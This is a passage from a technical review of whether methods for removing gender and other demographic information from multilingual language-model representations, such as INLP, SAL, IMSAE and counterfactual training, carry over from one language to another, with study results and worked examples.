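| French, about a woman | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| French, about a man | (−2, −1) | (0, −1) |
| French, about a man | (−2, −3) | (0, −3) |

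A classifier trained on the English texts learns that a positive first number means a woman, and it also classifies all four French texts correctly. Removal learned from English sets the first number to zero, so the English texts about women and men then have identical representations. But in the French texts the second number is still positive for women and negative for men, so a new classifier trained on French also classifies all four correctly.

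The result of testing this removal depends on the choice of attacker. The original English classifier uses only the first number, which is now zero for every text, so anyone who checked the French texts with it would conclude that gender information had been removed.

In this example, removal learned from French would work in English, because French uses both numbers and INLP would delete both. In mBERT, removal failed in both directions for every pair of languages, so each language must have signs of gender that removal learned from the others misses. English possessives may be one such sign. "Her career" reveals the person's gender, but French "sa carrière" does not, because "sa" agrees with the noun.

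### Signs of gender that differ between languages

Gonen and colleagues did not identify what the weaker directions represent. Grammar is one plausible source, because languages mark gender differently, as the translated TED talks showed.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Cues*, measured how much such differences matter. They had 12 language models write stories and news articles about people in 18 occupations, in English, French and Chinese. They then converted the texts into vectors with a multilingual encoder and trained a linear classifier in each language to predict the main character's gender. The classifiers were almost always right on the full texts. Deleting the character's name and a list of openly gendered words lowered their AUC (0.5 is chance) by 0.23 to 0.37 in English and 0.32 to 0.34 in Chinese, but by at most 0.04 in French. French texts therefore contain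 many other signs of gender, presumably including the endings of nouns and adjectives. Removing the signs that English texts rely on would leave most of these in place.

These texts and the biographies both concern the gender of the person described. An author's gender is harder to predict, because authors seldom state it. *Bleaching Text* (van der Goot, Ljubešić and colleagues, 2018) predicted the gender of Twitter users in English, Dutch, French, Portuguese and Spanish, with equal numbers of women and men, so guessing would average 50%. Classifiers based on words and letter sequences averaged 80.5% within a language and 53.7% when applied to another language. Much of that drop is unavoidable because the languages use different words. But a classifier that used word vectors mapped into one shared space, and was trained on the other four languages, averaged only 59.8%.

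The researchers got somewhat better results using only abstract patterns, such as word length, punctuation and the presence of emoji, instead of the words themselves. Trained on four languages and tested on the fifth, this version averaged 63.9%. In several languages, emoji were associated with women and quotation marks with men. Some signs of an author's gender do cross languages, but in these tests they were much weaker than the signs in the biographies. The experiments predate mBERT, and a modern encoder might capture more signs that languages share.

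### What the mBERT result implies for an adversary

Gonen and colleagues used INLP to analyse mBERT, not to propose a debiasing method. Unlike INLP, adversarial training changes the encoder, which could make transfer better or worse. mBERT may compute a person's gender in a lower layer, using parameters shared by every language, and many of the directions in later layers may depend on that result. If so, training against an English adversary might also weaken the French directions. But training could also defeat the adversary by changing only how the encoder processes English.

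Even after the researchers had removed every direction they could find in English, the French representations still allowed 95.1% accuracy. An English adversary would have to remove the cues behind that figure without any French examples, and its loss does not measure them. Adversarial training often fails to remove all the demographic information even in English, so it seems unlikely to succeed in French without French data, but nobody has run the experiment.

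The evidence also comes from a single model released in 2018, and only its last layer. Earlier work placed the alignment between languages in mBERT's lower layers, so removal might transfer better there. All three languages are European, and French and Spanish are closely related. The gender labels are binary, and the researchers advise caution in applying their conclusions to other notions of gender.

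### Shared grammar and shared concepts in newer models

Larger models share more of their encoding between languages, at least for grammar. In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) studied Llama 3 and Aya 23, each with about eight billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's internal vector as a combination of a few features from a very large set. For each language and grammatical concept, such as gender, number or tense, they trained a linear classifier and listed the 32 features that most affected its prediction.

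Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was on the list for all 15 studied languages that inflect for grammatical gender. When the researchers switched off every feature shared by at least two languages, the classifiers' average performance in Llama 3 fell to 61%. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of the features brought it to 64%.

This removal appears to work in every language at once, but the researchers tested it with the same classifiers they had used to find the features. They do not describe training new ones, which might have found gender elsewhere, as in the two-dimensional example. Grammatical gender is also a property of words, so the French word "table" is feminine whoever writes it.

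To find when shared concepts appear, Körner and colleagues ran their transplant test on 26 checkpoints from EuroLLM's training. Throughout training, vectors averaged over several languages did about as well as vectors taken from English alone, which suggests that the model doesn't first build separate concepts for each language and merge them later. For the last tenth of training, EuroLLM's developers used translations between many different languages, whereas earlier translations had mostly involved English. Ordinary translation then improved, particularly for languages with less data, such as Estonian and Finnish.

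Averaging discards whatever is specific to one language, so a successful transplant does not show that languages share everything about a concept. The French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" on its own but as "attorney" with the averaged vectors, which lose the double meaning. Some transplants produced the right concept in the wrong grammatical form, a category that includes "actress" for "actor". These made up a larger share of the errors in Russian, which has complex word endings. The study covers only nouns, so it does not show how the model encodes an author's style.

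### Stereotypes and the neurons behind them

Two studies from late 2026 looked for the parts of a model that produce stereotyped answers, and found less sharing between languages. In *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*, Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) examined versions of Llama, Gemma and Olmo with four to eight billion parameters, in English, Chinese, German and Filipino. They gave each model sentences with a blank, such as "___ are always too sensitive", which could be filled with "women" or "men". They raised each neuron's activity from zero to its normal level and calculated how much this increased the difference between the probabilities of the stereotyped answer and the alternative. They defined each language's bias neurons as the 500 with the largest effect.

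Any two languages shared between 33 and 153 of these 500 bias neurons (6.6% to 30.6%). English and Chinese generally shared the most, with 30.6% in Llama and 16.8% in Olmo. Chinese and Filipino shared the fewest, in Olmo. The researchers conclude that bias neurons are largely distinct in each language, and that languages with plenty of training data share more of them.

The overlap is still far above chance. Llama has about 459,000 neurons of this type, so two random sets of 500 would share fewer than one on average. Most of the bias neurons are in the last two layers, but even random sets drawn only from those layers would overlap by less than 2%. The low figures for Filipino may also reflect a difference in subject matter rather than language. The Filipino sentences cover only gender and sexuality, while the other languages also have sentences about religion, age, nationality, disability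 and social class.

A model's last layers prepare its next word, which differs between languages even when the concept is the same. *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) found that classifiers could best distinguish stereotyped from correct answers using the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, while the last layers had the most influence on the answer. The two peaks were 36% to 53% of the model's depth apart. Low overlap between languages in the neurons that influence the output is therefore compatible with more sharing in the middle layers, where a classifier reads the information most easily.

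Tumurchuluun and colleagues also switched off individual features and measured how stereotype scores changed in English, Spanish and Dutch. They call a feature language-agnostic if the standard deviation of its effects across languages is less than half their average size. For example, a feature passes if switching it off changes the scores by −0.10, −0.09 and −0.11, but fails if the changes are −0.10, +0.05 and −0.02. In the four sets of features they tested, only 6% to 18% passed. The true share could be higher, because average effects were close to zero in two of the sets, and random variation alone can make a feature fail when effects are that small.

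Neither study measured leakage, meaning whether a classifier could still identify a person's gender after the intervention. But both add to the evidence that an intervention chosen for its effect in one language may have little effect, or the opposite effect, in another.

### Race, age and other attributes

The datasets in all these languages divide people into women and men, so the gender categories correspond. Racial categories may not, because the literal translation of an English label can differ from the category people use. Zhang, Njuguna and Feng (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models*, machine-translated 4,900 unfinished English sentences about social groups into Swahili. Native speakers who checked the results found that the software had translated "mixed-race" literally, although Swahili has its own word, "chotara".

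The researchers had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded by newer models, complete the sentences in each language, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers. Overall, GPT-5.2 gave stereotyped answers about equally often in English (43.4%) and Swahili (44.8%), but for race and ethnicity the rate rose from 39.2% in English to 51.2% in Swahili. Claude also compared the meaning of each English answer with that of its Swahili counterpart. GPT-5.2's answers were similar in 57.0% of the pairs about age but only 31.2% of those about race.

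Stereotypes can also differ between languages even when the rates are equal. When asked what people would think of a successful woman, Gemini answered in English that she was "bossy or difficult" and in Swahili that perhaps she had been lucky or had help. For a man, it mentioned intelligence and ability in both languages.

This study mainly compares outputs, which could differ between languages even if a model encoded a group identically in both, because each language has its own habits of expression. Translation errors could also cause differences, and the researchers did not measure how much answers vary between two English wordings of the same sentence. They also ran a small test on the internal states of a three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model, using 27 pairs of sentences. The words the model was preparing to produce in English and Swahili diverged steadily through most of its layers,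 which the researchers interpret as a sign of separate representations. But these predictions would diverge even if the underlying concept were shared, because the model has to produce different words in each language.

In better-resourced languages, too, differences in output depend on the attribute. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) compared eleven models' decisions in English and Mandarin. The average effect of gender was about twice as large in Mandarin (0.154) as in English (0.079), and its direction was more consistent. Across 15 pairs of scenarios covering all the attributes tested, the bias pointed the same way in nine, opposite ways in three, and was absent in the other three.

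Adversarial training is harder to transfer between languages for race than for gender. Polish tweets do not contain spellings such as "Naw", which helped Elazar and Goldberg's attacker predict race, and Polish society may not divide people into the same groups. In that case, an adversary trained on English tweets would remove a distinction with no clear Polish counterpart and leave in place others that matter in Poland.

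Age, by contrast, is measured the same way in every country, but signs of it in text are faint, and slang differs between languages. Shu, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Cross-Language Speaker Attribute Prediction Using MIL and RL*, predicted the gender and age of Twitter users from collections of their tweets in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Their best F1 scores were 0.58 for gender and 0.16 for age, which they divided into six groups.

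Shu and colleagues also used an adversary, but theirs predicted the language of the tweets, so the encoder learned to hide language rather than users' traits. This usually made gender easier to predict. With XLM-R, F1 rose from 0.37 to 0.54 in the best case. A classifier that always predicts the larger group would score 0.37 if that group made up 60% of users, so the original classifier had probably learned nothing, and part of the gain may come from fixing failed training. Still, hiding language clearly does not hide gender, and it may strengthen the cues that languages share. For age, the gains were small and the scores stayed low. This makes age hard to debias, because an adversary that can barely predict it gives the encoder little information about what to remove.

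## Removing an attribute with data from other languages

The third claim in the argument for transfer is that removal learned in one language works in others. A direct test would train an encoder against a gender adversary on English texts, then train a new attacker on the encoder's representations of Polish texts. No published study appears to have done this or measured performance gaps in a second language after such training. Huang and the other researchers who trained demographic adversaries outside English had labels in every language they tested. Single adversaries applied across several languages usually predicted the language of the text, not a trait of its author.

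Most of the evidence comes from linear methods, which compute a projection from source-language texts and apply it to the representations of target-language texts. This evidence is only a partial guide to adversarial training, which changes encoder parameters that all the languages share, whereas a projection leaves the encoder unchanged.

### One English direction applied to Chinese

An early success came from Liang, Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Monolingual and Multilingual Reduction of Gender Bias in Contextualized Representations*. They took 23 masculine and 23 feminine English words, such as "father" and "sister", and recorded a model's vectors for thousands of their occurrences in Wikipedia. Their method, DensRay, looks for a direction along which words of different genders lie far apart and words of the same gender lie close together. If d is the difference between two words' vectors,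 DensRay finds the direction q of length 1 that maximises

Σ (qᵀd)² over pairs of different gender − Σ (qᵀd)² over pairs of the same gender

For each layer, the researchers use a standard matrix calculation to find one direction exactly, then delete the part of every word's vector that lies along it.

They tested the result on 320 sentences such as "___ is a professor" by measuring the difference between the model's log probabilities for "he" and "she". For "professor", an English BERT model gave "he" 84% and "she" 13%, a log difference of 1.86. After debiasing, the probabilities were 53% and 37%, a log difference of 0.36. The average difference over all the sentences fell from 1.98 to 0.36. They then computed directions from English words in mBERT and applied them to Chinese. They conclude that English data is enough to reduce bias in Chinese.

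This is consistent with the finding that 100 rounds of INLP on English left gender almost fully predictable from mBERT's French representations. DensRay deletes one direction per layer, probably close to the strongest one, and the strongest directions are the ones that languages share. The test with "he" and "she" also could not detect any gender information that remained along weaker directions, because these have little effect on the choice of pronoun. A classifier trained on Chinese texts might still have found it.

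Liang and colleagues consider removing bias from the underlying model largely independent of language, and they distinguish it from handling how bias appears in a particular language. Chinese is a convenient target for the second task because its nouns do not mark gender, whereas most German nouns for people do, as in "Studenten" and "Studentinnen" for male and female students.

### Simple transfer from English

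Shao and colleagues tested transfer on the Multilingual BiasBios data by computing each removal from English biographies and applying it to all three languages. They then measured the true-positive-rate gap between women and men in occupation prediction. Besides SAL and INLP, they used SentenceDebias, which finds the main directions in which sentence representations vary when the gendered words in the sentences change.

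| Model and language | Gap before | SAL from English | INLP from English | SentenceDebias from English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT, English | 15.4 | 13.5 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| mBERT, German | 27.6 | 23.1 | 25.4 | 25.2 |
| mBERT, French | 22.8 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Llama 3.1, English | 13.7 | 13.0 | 13.9 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, German | 26.8 | 27.0 | 26.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3.1, French | 25.0 | 25.1 | 26.1 | 26.0 |
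| Mistral 7B, English | 14.0 | 12.7 | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Mistral 7B, German | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| Mistral 7B, French | 23.1 | 21.7 | 22.7 | 21.0 |

SAL computed from English data produced only one large improvement, narrowing the gap for German in mBERT by 4.5 points, and this is hard to attribute to transfer. When the researchers computed SAL from German biographies instead, the gap narrowed by only 0.3 points. If the English data had helped by erasing German gender information, the German data should have helped at least as much.

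Chance may explain part of it. The German collection has only about 2,900 biographies of women, spread over 27 occupations, and only some of these biographies are in the test set. If an occupation has four women in the test set, changing the prediction for one of them moves that occupation's gap by 25 points and the simple average over all occupations by almost one point.

Averaged across all eight models tested, SAL computed from English narrowed the German and French gaps by 0.6 points each. SAL computed from the target language narrowed the German gap by 1.2 points and the French gap by 2.9. When mBERT is excluded, English data has almost no average effect on the German gap.

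These figures do not measure how much gender information remains. Removal can even widen a gap. In the instruction-tuned version of Mistral Nemo, SentenceDebias computed from German biographies widened the German gap from 26.6 to 32.4 points.

### How IMSAE combines languages

Shao and colleagues designed Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure (IMSAE) to make better use of several source languages. It extends SAL as follows:

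1. Choose a series of groups of source languages, for example English and French together, then English alone, then French alone.
2. For the first group, multiply each text's representation by a number for its attribute (say 1 for women and −1 for men) and add up the results. If women and men are equally common, the sum points from the men's average to the women's.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the direction most strongly associated with the attribute, and project it out. (For attributes with more than two values, there may be several directions.)
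4. Compute the sum for the next group, apply the projections made so far, and project out whatever association is left. Repeat for every group.
5. Combine the projections into one matrix P and replace each target-language representation x with Px.

In its most general form, IMSAE uses every possible group of languages, or seven groups for three languages. The reported main experiments start with all the source languages together and then take each one alone. The reverse order gave similar results.

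Pooling all the languages and running SAL once would be simpler, but with a two-valued attribute SAL would find only one direction, because the pooled sum is a single vector. That direction combines those of the individual languages, with more weight on languages with more texts, and may not match any of them.

In an invented example, each representation has three numbers. Three-quarters of the labelled texts are in English, the rest are in French, and none are in Spanish or Polish. The table gives the difference between the women's average and the men's average in each language.

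| Language | Original difference | After the pooled step | After a further step on English alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | (4, 0, 0) | (0.4, −1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| French | (0, 4, 0) | (−1.2, 3.6, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Spanish | (2, 2, 0) | (−0.4, 1.2, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Polish | (2, 2, 3) | (−0.4, 1.2, 3) | (0, 0, 3) |

The pooled direction is (3, 1, 0). Projecting it out removes most of the English difference but only about 5% of the length of the French one. The English-only step then removes the rest of the English difference. It also removes the rest of the French difference, which in this example lies along the same line. Together, the two steps set the first two numbers to zero for every language. This removes the Spanish difference too, because it is a mixture of the English and French ones.

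The Polish difference also has a part that neither source language contains, so no number of steps on English and French would find it. Shao and colleagues exclude this case by assuming shared prototypes, but they acknowledge that this assumption may not hold for very different languages. The weaker gender directions in mBERT appear to differ even between English, French and Spanish, so real languages may resemble the Polish row more than the Spanish one.

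### Biographies with several source languages

The next table averages the results for mBERT, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B over English, German and French. The average gap before any removal was 21.3 points.

| Data used to compute the removal | Average fall in the gap |
|---|---|
| One other language (SAL) | 0.4 points |
| Both other languages (IMSAE) | 0.6 points |
| All three languages, pooled once | 1.1 points |
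| All three languages (IMSAE) | 2.4 points |
| Target language only (SAL) | 2.6 points |

When target-language data was available, working through groups of languages was clearly better than pooling. But adding other languages to the target language did not help on average. Shao and colleagues write that the added languages reduced bias further in two of the three models, but in their figures the average gap is lower only for mBERT.

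Without target-language data, IMSAE reduced the gap about a quarter as much as removal computed from the target language's own data. Its results were most consistent in French, where removal computed from English and German narrowed the gap in seven of the eight models and left it unchanged in the other. The average reduction was 1.2 points, roughly the sum of the reductions from English alone (0.6) and German alone (0.5). Using French biographies reduced the gap by an average of 2.9 points.

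The researchers also plot mBERT's French representations in two dimensions. Biographies of women and men form separate clusters before removal and mix afterwards, even when the removal used no French data. However, the plot reduces hundreds of dimensions to two and mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so a classifier trained on the full representations might still separate the groups, as one did after INLP on English.

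### Hate speech

The hate-speech tweets allow the same comparison for more attributes and for five languages. The table shows the average change in mBERT's gap, calculated from the researchers' results. A negative number is an improvement. Country means whether the author lives in the United States, and race means whether the author is white or non-white.

| Attribute | Target language only | One other language | All other languages (IMSAE) | All five languages (IMSAE) |
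|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −1.5 | 0.0 | −1.2 | −2.7 |
| Race | −0.6 | +0.2 | −1.8 | −0.2 |
| Age | 0.0 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −5.7 |
| Country | −1.4 | +0.3 | −2.3 | −3.7 |

Removing an attribute with data from one other language had essentially no effect. With data from all the other languages, IMSAE narrowed the gap on average for every attribute, but widened it in seven of the 18 individual cases, including three of the five for gender. Shao and colleagues suggest that grammatical gender in some languages creates a structural barrier to transfer.

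For three attributes, data from the other languages apparently worked better than the target language's own data. The most extreme case was age in English, where tweets in the other four languages cut the gap from 9.1 points to 0.1, while the much larger set of English tweets left it at 9.5. Removing age information does not easily explain this result, because English labels should locate the English age direction more accurately than Italian or Polish labels can. IMSAE also deletes more directions than a single run of SAL, so some of the change may come from disturbing the classifier in other ways. The benefit also varied between models. In Llama 3, the average improvement for age was only 0.3 points, and the gap grew by more than three points in both Polish and Portuguese.

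Some of the most impressive results may have occurred because the classifier failed. With data from all five languages, the Polish gap fell to exactly zero for gender, race and age. According to Lin and colleagues, only 8.9% of the Polish tweets contain hate speech, and all 10,919 come from just 86 users. A classifier that never flagged a Polish tweet would be right about 91% of the time and have no gap. The debiased classifier's accuracy was 91.1% in the race test and 90.4% in the age test, which is consistent with such "false fairness" but does not prove it.

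### User reputation on Stack Exchange

Shao and colleagues also collected posts from the English, Portuguese and Russian versions of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Users wrote the Russian posts in Russian, so none are translations. The classifier predicts whether a post is helpful (at least four upvotes) or not (no upvotes). The attribute to be removed is whether the author's reputation on the site is in the top 1% or the bottom 98%. Reputation is not a demographic trait, but a model might still detect it from the text.

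Upvotes are a major source of reputation, so the task and the attribute are closely related. In these results for mBERT, removing the attribute also hurts performance on the task.

| Posts | Accuracy before | Accuracy, own data | Accuracy, other languages | Gap before | Gap, own data | Gap, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.5% | 63.2% | 63.3% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Portuguese | 78.3% | 58.7% | 58.6% | 16.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
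| Russian | 70.0% | 58.1% | 69.4% | 18.0 | 2.9 | 17.9 |

For English and Portuguese, IMSAE did as well without target-language data as SAL did with it, but it reduced accuracy by the same amount. It had almost no effect for Russian. The researchers suggest that Russian's script, case system and word order make transfer harder. Results for Llama 3.1 and Mistral follow the same pattern, with Russian gaps narrowing by less than a point.

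Another of the researchers' tests does not fit the idea that English and Portuguese share a direction for reputation, though the Portuguese result looks like strong evidence for it. When they used one source language at a time, the Portuguese gap stayed at 16.2 points on average. If posts in both languages encoded reputation along the same direction, English alone should have removed much of the gap. It is unclear why English and Russian together succeeded when neither seems to have had an effect alone.

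### Removing bias in a space learned from translations

If languages encode an attribute along different directions, bringing their representations closer together before removing the attribute might help. Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, tried this with Aya Expanse, a multilingual language model with eight billion parameters. When they plotted its representations of 100 sentences in English, French, German and Dutch, the representations clustered by language, even though the sentences were translations of one another.

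The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, on 152,938 sentences from TED talks in the same four languages. A single encoder for all four languages compresses the model's representation of a sentence to 128 numbers. A separate decoder for each language rebuilds a full representation from those numbers. For an English sentence and its German translation, training minimises four errors at once: rebuilding the English from the English, the German from the German, the German from the English, and the English from the German. Rebuilding each language from the other encourages the encoder to place translations close together, and the plotted translations overlapped in the compressed space.

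INLP and SentenceDebias were applied to either the original or the compressed representations. The bias score is the distance of the stereotype score from the ideal 50%, averaged over gender, race and religion. In this table, all the data used for the removal was in English.

| Test language | No debiasing | INLP, original space | INLP, compressed space | SentenceDebias, original space | SentenceDebias, compressed space |
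|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 14.2 | 13.6 | 7.5 | 11.4 | 10.0 |
| French | 16.9 | 15.3 | 10.6 | 16.1 | 9.4 |
| German | 11.4 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 11.7 | 6.9 |
| Dutch | 16.1 | 16.7 | 5.8 | 16.1 | 7.8 |

Removal computed from English had little effect in the other languages in the original space, but in the compressed space it lowered every score, by up to 64% in Dutch. Each score comes from samples of only 40 sentence pairs, but the improvement appears in all eight comparisons.

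Better transfer may not fully explain the improvement. With INLP, the compressed space also lowered the English score from 13.6 to 7.5, about as large an improvement as in French or German, although removal computed from English and tested on English involves no transfer. Compressing a representation into 128 numbers and rebuilding it discards information on its own. The main results do not include a run through the autoencoder without debiasing, which would show how much of the improvement comes from compression. The SentenceDebias results are better evidence for transfer, since the compressed space improved on the original by 1.4 points in English and by 4.7 to 8.3 points in the other languages.

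### Aligning languages while hiding the attribute

Lin and colleagues combine alignment and debiasing in one training process for mBERT, using the hate-speech tweets. Their method is contrastive learning, which pulls chosen pairs of texts together in the representation space, relative to the other texts in the batch. The total loss is

α · F + β · D + (1 − α − β) · C

where C is the ordinary classification loss and the weights α and β set the balance. F pulls together tweets in different languages that have the same task label, such as a hateful tweet in Spanish and one in English. D pulls together tweets with the same task label whose authors differ in the protected attribute. Hateful tweets by women move towards hateful tweets by men, which should make gender harder to detect.

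The researchers trained the model without F and then without D to measure each part's contribution. The table shows unfairness in percentage points, averaged over languages. The measure is Huang's, but with false-positive rates only.

| Attribute | Full method | Without aligning languages (F) | Without hiding the attribute (D) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3.6 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| Age | 5.4 | 6.8 | 5.4 |
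| Country | 4.5 | 12.2 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 2.3 | 5.0 | 5.2 |

Alignment mattered more than the debiasing step for age and country, and nearly as much for gender and ethnicity. The effect was clearest in Spanish. Without alignment, unfairness there more than doubled for every attribute, rising from 1.2 to 15.1 points for age. In English, which has far more tweets, unfairness changed by at most 1.2 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the sizes of the differences are uncertain.

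The attribute labels came from all five languages, so this was not zero-shot transfer. The way F chooses its pairs also suggests another explanation for the benefit. Two hateful tweets in different languages may have nothing in common except that they are hateful, so pulling their representations together encourages the encoder to keep the task label and drop everything else, including signs of the author's gender or age. That could reduce unfairness even if the languages shared no gender direction.

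### Removing the language itself

An adversary that predicts each text's language can push the encoder to make languages indistinguishable, which aligns them without translations or task labels. Rocha and Lopes Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Robust Auxiliary Tasks for Language Adaptation*, tested whether this helps a model trained on English work in Arabic, German and Chinese. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

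| Target language | Word vectors, no adversary | Word vectors, adversary | mBERT, no adversary | mBERT, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 41.0% | 45.6% | 57.1% | 57.4% |
| German | 41.5% | 46.2% | 62.7% | 61.6% |
| Chinese | 41.1% | 47.9% | 63.2% | 63.0% |

The adversary improved a network that used older multilingual word vectors by 5.4 points on average, but made no significant difference with mBERT. To explain the difference, the researchers reduced the representations of 500 English and 500 German sentences to two dimensions and measured the distance between the two sets. With word vectors, the adversary cut the distance from 40.0 to 12.4. With mBERT, the distance was already only 8.0, and the adversary reduced it to 6.6.

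mBERT is also the model in which removal of gender directions failed to transfer between English, French and Spanish. Its languages were already close together by this measure, so closeness alone evidently does not make them encode gender in the same way.

Shu and colleagues found that a language adversary usually made the gender of Twitter users easier to predict. This is what we would expect if aligning the languages merged their gender cues, because a classifier could then learn one rule for all of them. But the researchers report only overall scores for the five languages, and acknowledge that separate scores for each language would isolate transfer more directly. The gain was also about as large with RoBERTa, an encoder trained mainly on English, as with the multilingual encoders. In a harder test on transcripts of celebrity interviews in 40 languages, some of which had no training data,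 the improvements were smaller and rarely significant.

Recent work on larger models shows that information about language is hard to remove. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) used the same mathematics problems in 11 languages to estimate language directions in four models with seven to nine billion parameters. They then deleted ten directions. In three of the models, a classifier trained before the deletion fell to between 24% and 36% accuracy at identifying the language in the layers they singled out. A classifier trained after the deletion was more than 99.7% accurate. In the middle layers, the ten directions accounted for less than half of the difference between a problem and its translation.

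Deleting language directions can also change which language a model answers in. In one version of the experiment, the share of correct answers from the model Qwen2.5 rose from 62.8% to 65.8%, but the share of answers in the question's language fell from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in the question's language fell from 62.6% to 53.8%. Deleting a single direction avoided most of this damage and raised that combined share slightly, to 64.2%.

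Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Representation Alignment by Token-Level Optimal Transport in a Language-Agnostic Space*, avoid the problem by removing the language information only temporarily. They use LEACE to split each word's vector into a part that identifies the language and a remainder, align the remainders of an English sentence and its translation word by word, and then add the language part back. This improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points in other languages, and the models still answered in the language of the question. A debiasing method could similarly remove gender from the aligned remainder, but any gender information in the language part would return when that part was added back.

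Their experiment also tests whether an erasure carries over to languages that supplied no data. They computed LEACE from 12 languages and applied it to six others in Llama 3.1. After erasure, sentences in the original 12 languages mixed together, but those in the six new languages still clustered partly by language. Erasure therefore worked less well on the new languages, even with 12 source languages instead of one. However, this test is harder than removing an attribute such as gender, whose categories are already in the data, because the attribute here is language and each new language is a new category.

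### Merging cues or discarding them

Alignment could help removal by merging directions, so that a gendered word ending in French shifts the representation in the same way as "she" does in English. A removal computed from English would then remove both cues. But alignment could also discard the French cue. "Je suis né" and "je suis née" both translate as "I was born", so training that pulls translations together pulls both French sentences towards the same English one, which shrinks the difference between them without any gender labels. When an English sentence contains "her" and its French translation contains "elle", both show gender, so the same training would tend to merge the cues.

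Peng and colleagues trained their autoencoder to rebuild French from English and also from French. The first task encourages it to ignore French endings that cannot be predicted from English, while the second encourages it to keep them.

Training an attacker on French labels before and after each step could distinguish the two effects. Merging makes gender no harder to read before removal, and possibly easier, while discarding makes it harder to read even without removal. Peng and colleagues measured stereotype scores and Lin and colleagues measured false-positive rates, so neither study shows which effect produced its improvement.

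Alignment through translations probably does neither for an author's own style. The slang, spelling and emoji that suggest a Polish user's age seldom appear in transcripts of talks, so translated talks offer few pairs that match these features to their English counterparts.

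## Whether bias reduction by further training carries over

Developers can also reduce a model's bias by training it further, on rewritten text or on examples of good and bad answers, until it stops preferring stereotypes. This training does not try to remove an attribute from the model's representations. Papers that call debiasing transferable between languages often cite experiments of this kind. Most of these experiments measure stereotype scores, so a good result does not show that an attacker would fail to predict the attribute.

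### Results in four European languages

Reusens, Borchert and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Bias in Multilingual Language Models*, compared five debiasing methods on mBERT. They applied each method with data in one of four languages (English, French, German or Dutch) and then tested the model in all four.

Two of the methods train the model further on Wikipedia articles. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) copies each sentence that contains gendered words or other group terms, swaps those words, and adds the copy to the training text. If an article contains "The doctor went to his home", CDA adds "The doctor went to her home". Dropout regularisation uses the original text but randomly switches off parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the model to rely on any single association, such as the one between "doctor" and "he". SentenceDebias, INLP and DensRay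 are projections, which delete directions from the model's last-layer vectors without training the model further.

The test used CrowS-Pairs sentences about gender, race and religion, and the bias score was the distance of the stereotype score from the ideal 50%. On average across all language combinations, SentenceDebias lowered this distance by 13%, dropout by 10%, DensRay by 7% and INLP by 1%. CDA made almost no difference. The table shows the results for debiasing with only English data.

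| Test language | Before | SentenceDebias | INLP | DensRay | Dropout | CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.7 | 6.9 | 8.7 | 13.4 |
| French | 11.1 | 10.0 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 9.4 | 12.6 |
| German | 9.3 | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 9.8 | 10.8 |
| Dutch | 17.7 | 15.1 | 14.0 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 16.8 |

All five methods made the English score worse. Reusens and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, because mBERT's English score was already close to 50%. If a model prefers the stereotyped sentence in 56 of 100 pairs before debiasing and in 42 afterwards, its score's distance from 50% grows from six points to eight, even though the model no longer favours stereotypes.

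Overcorrection also makes it hard to compare languages. For example, if a model prefers the stereotype in 60% of French pairs, debiasing with French data might lower this to 45%, and debiasing with German data might lower it to 52%. The German data would get the better score because 52% is closer to the ideal of 50%, even though it had only about half the effect. This probably happened in the experiment, since using the test language's own data often overcorrected, and the best results came from Dutch data for English, German data for French and French data for Dutch.

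The samples were also small, with 40 pairs each, so one changed preference moves a sample's score by 2.5 points. The researchers averaged over three samples, after finding that scores on samples of this size correlated reasonably well with scores on the full English test.

### Projections did better than further training

It would be easy to read these results as showing that further training carries over where projection fails. But SentenceDebias, the best technique, is itself a projection. With English data, it lowered the average score for French, German and Dutch by 17%. INLP lowered it by 14% and DensRay by 12%, although the researchers applied DensRay only to gender. Dropout lowered it by only 4%, and CDA raised it by 5%. (Dropout worked better with data in the other three languages.)

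Zhou and Lu (2025), in *Bias Beyond English*, found an even larger difference in XLM-R. They debiased the model with English Wikipedia articles and tested it in five languages, including Thai and Indonesian, which have much less text online.

| Test language | Reduction with CDA | Reduction with dropout | Reduction with SentenceDebias |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.7% | 9.6% | 22.4% |
| Chinese | 5.3% | 2.7% | 38.0% |
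| Russian | 6.3% | 5.0% | 23.9% |
| Indonesian | 5.1% | 5.1% | 22.9% |
| Thai | 3.9% | 4.6% | 34.3% |

Further training mostly affected only English, while the English projection worked at least as well in the other languages. Zhou and Lu suggest that languages share a set of bias directions.

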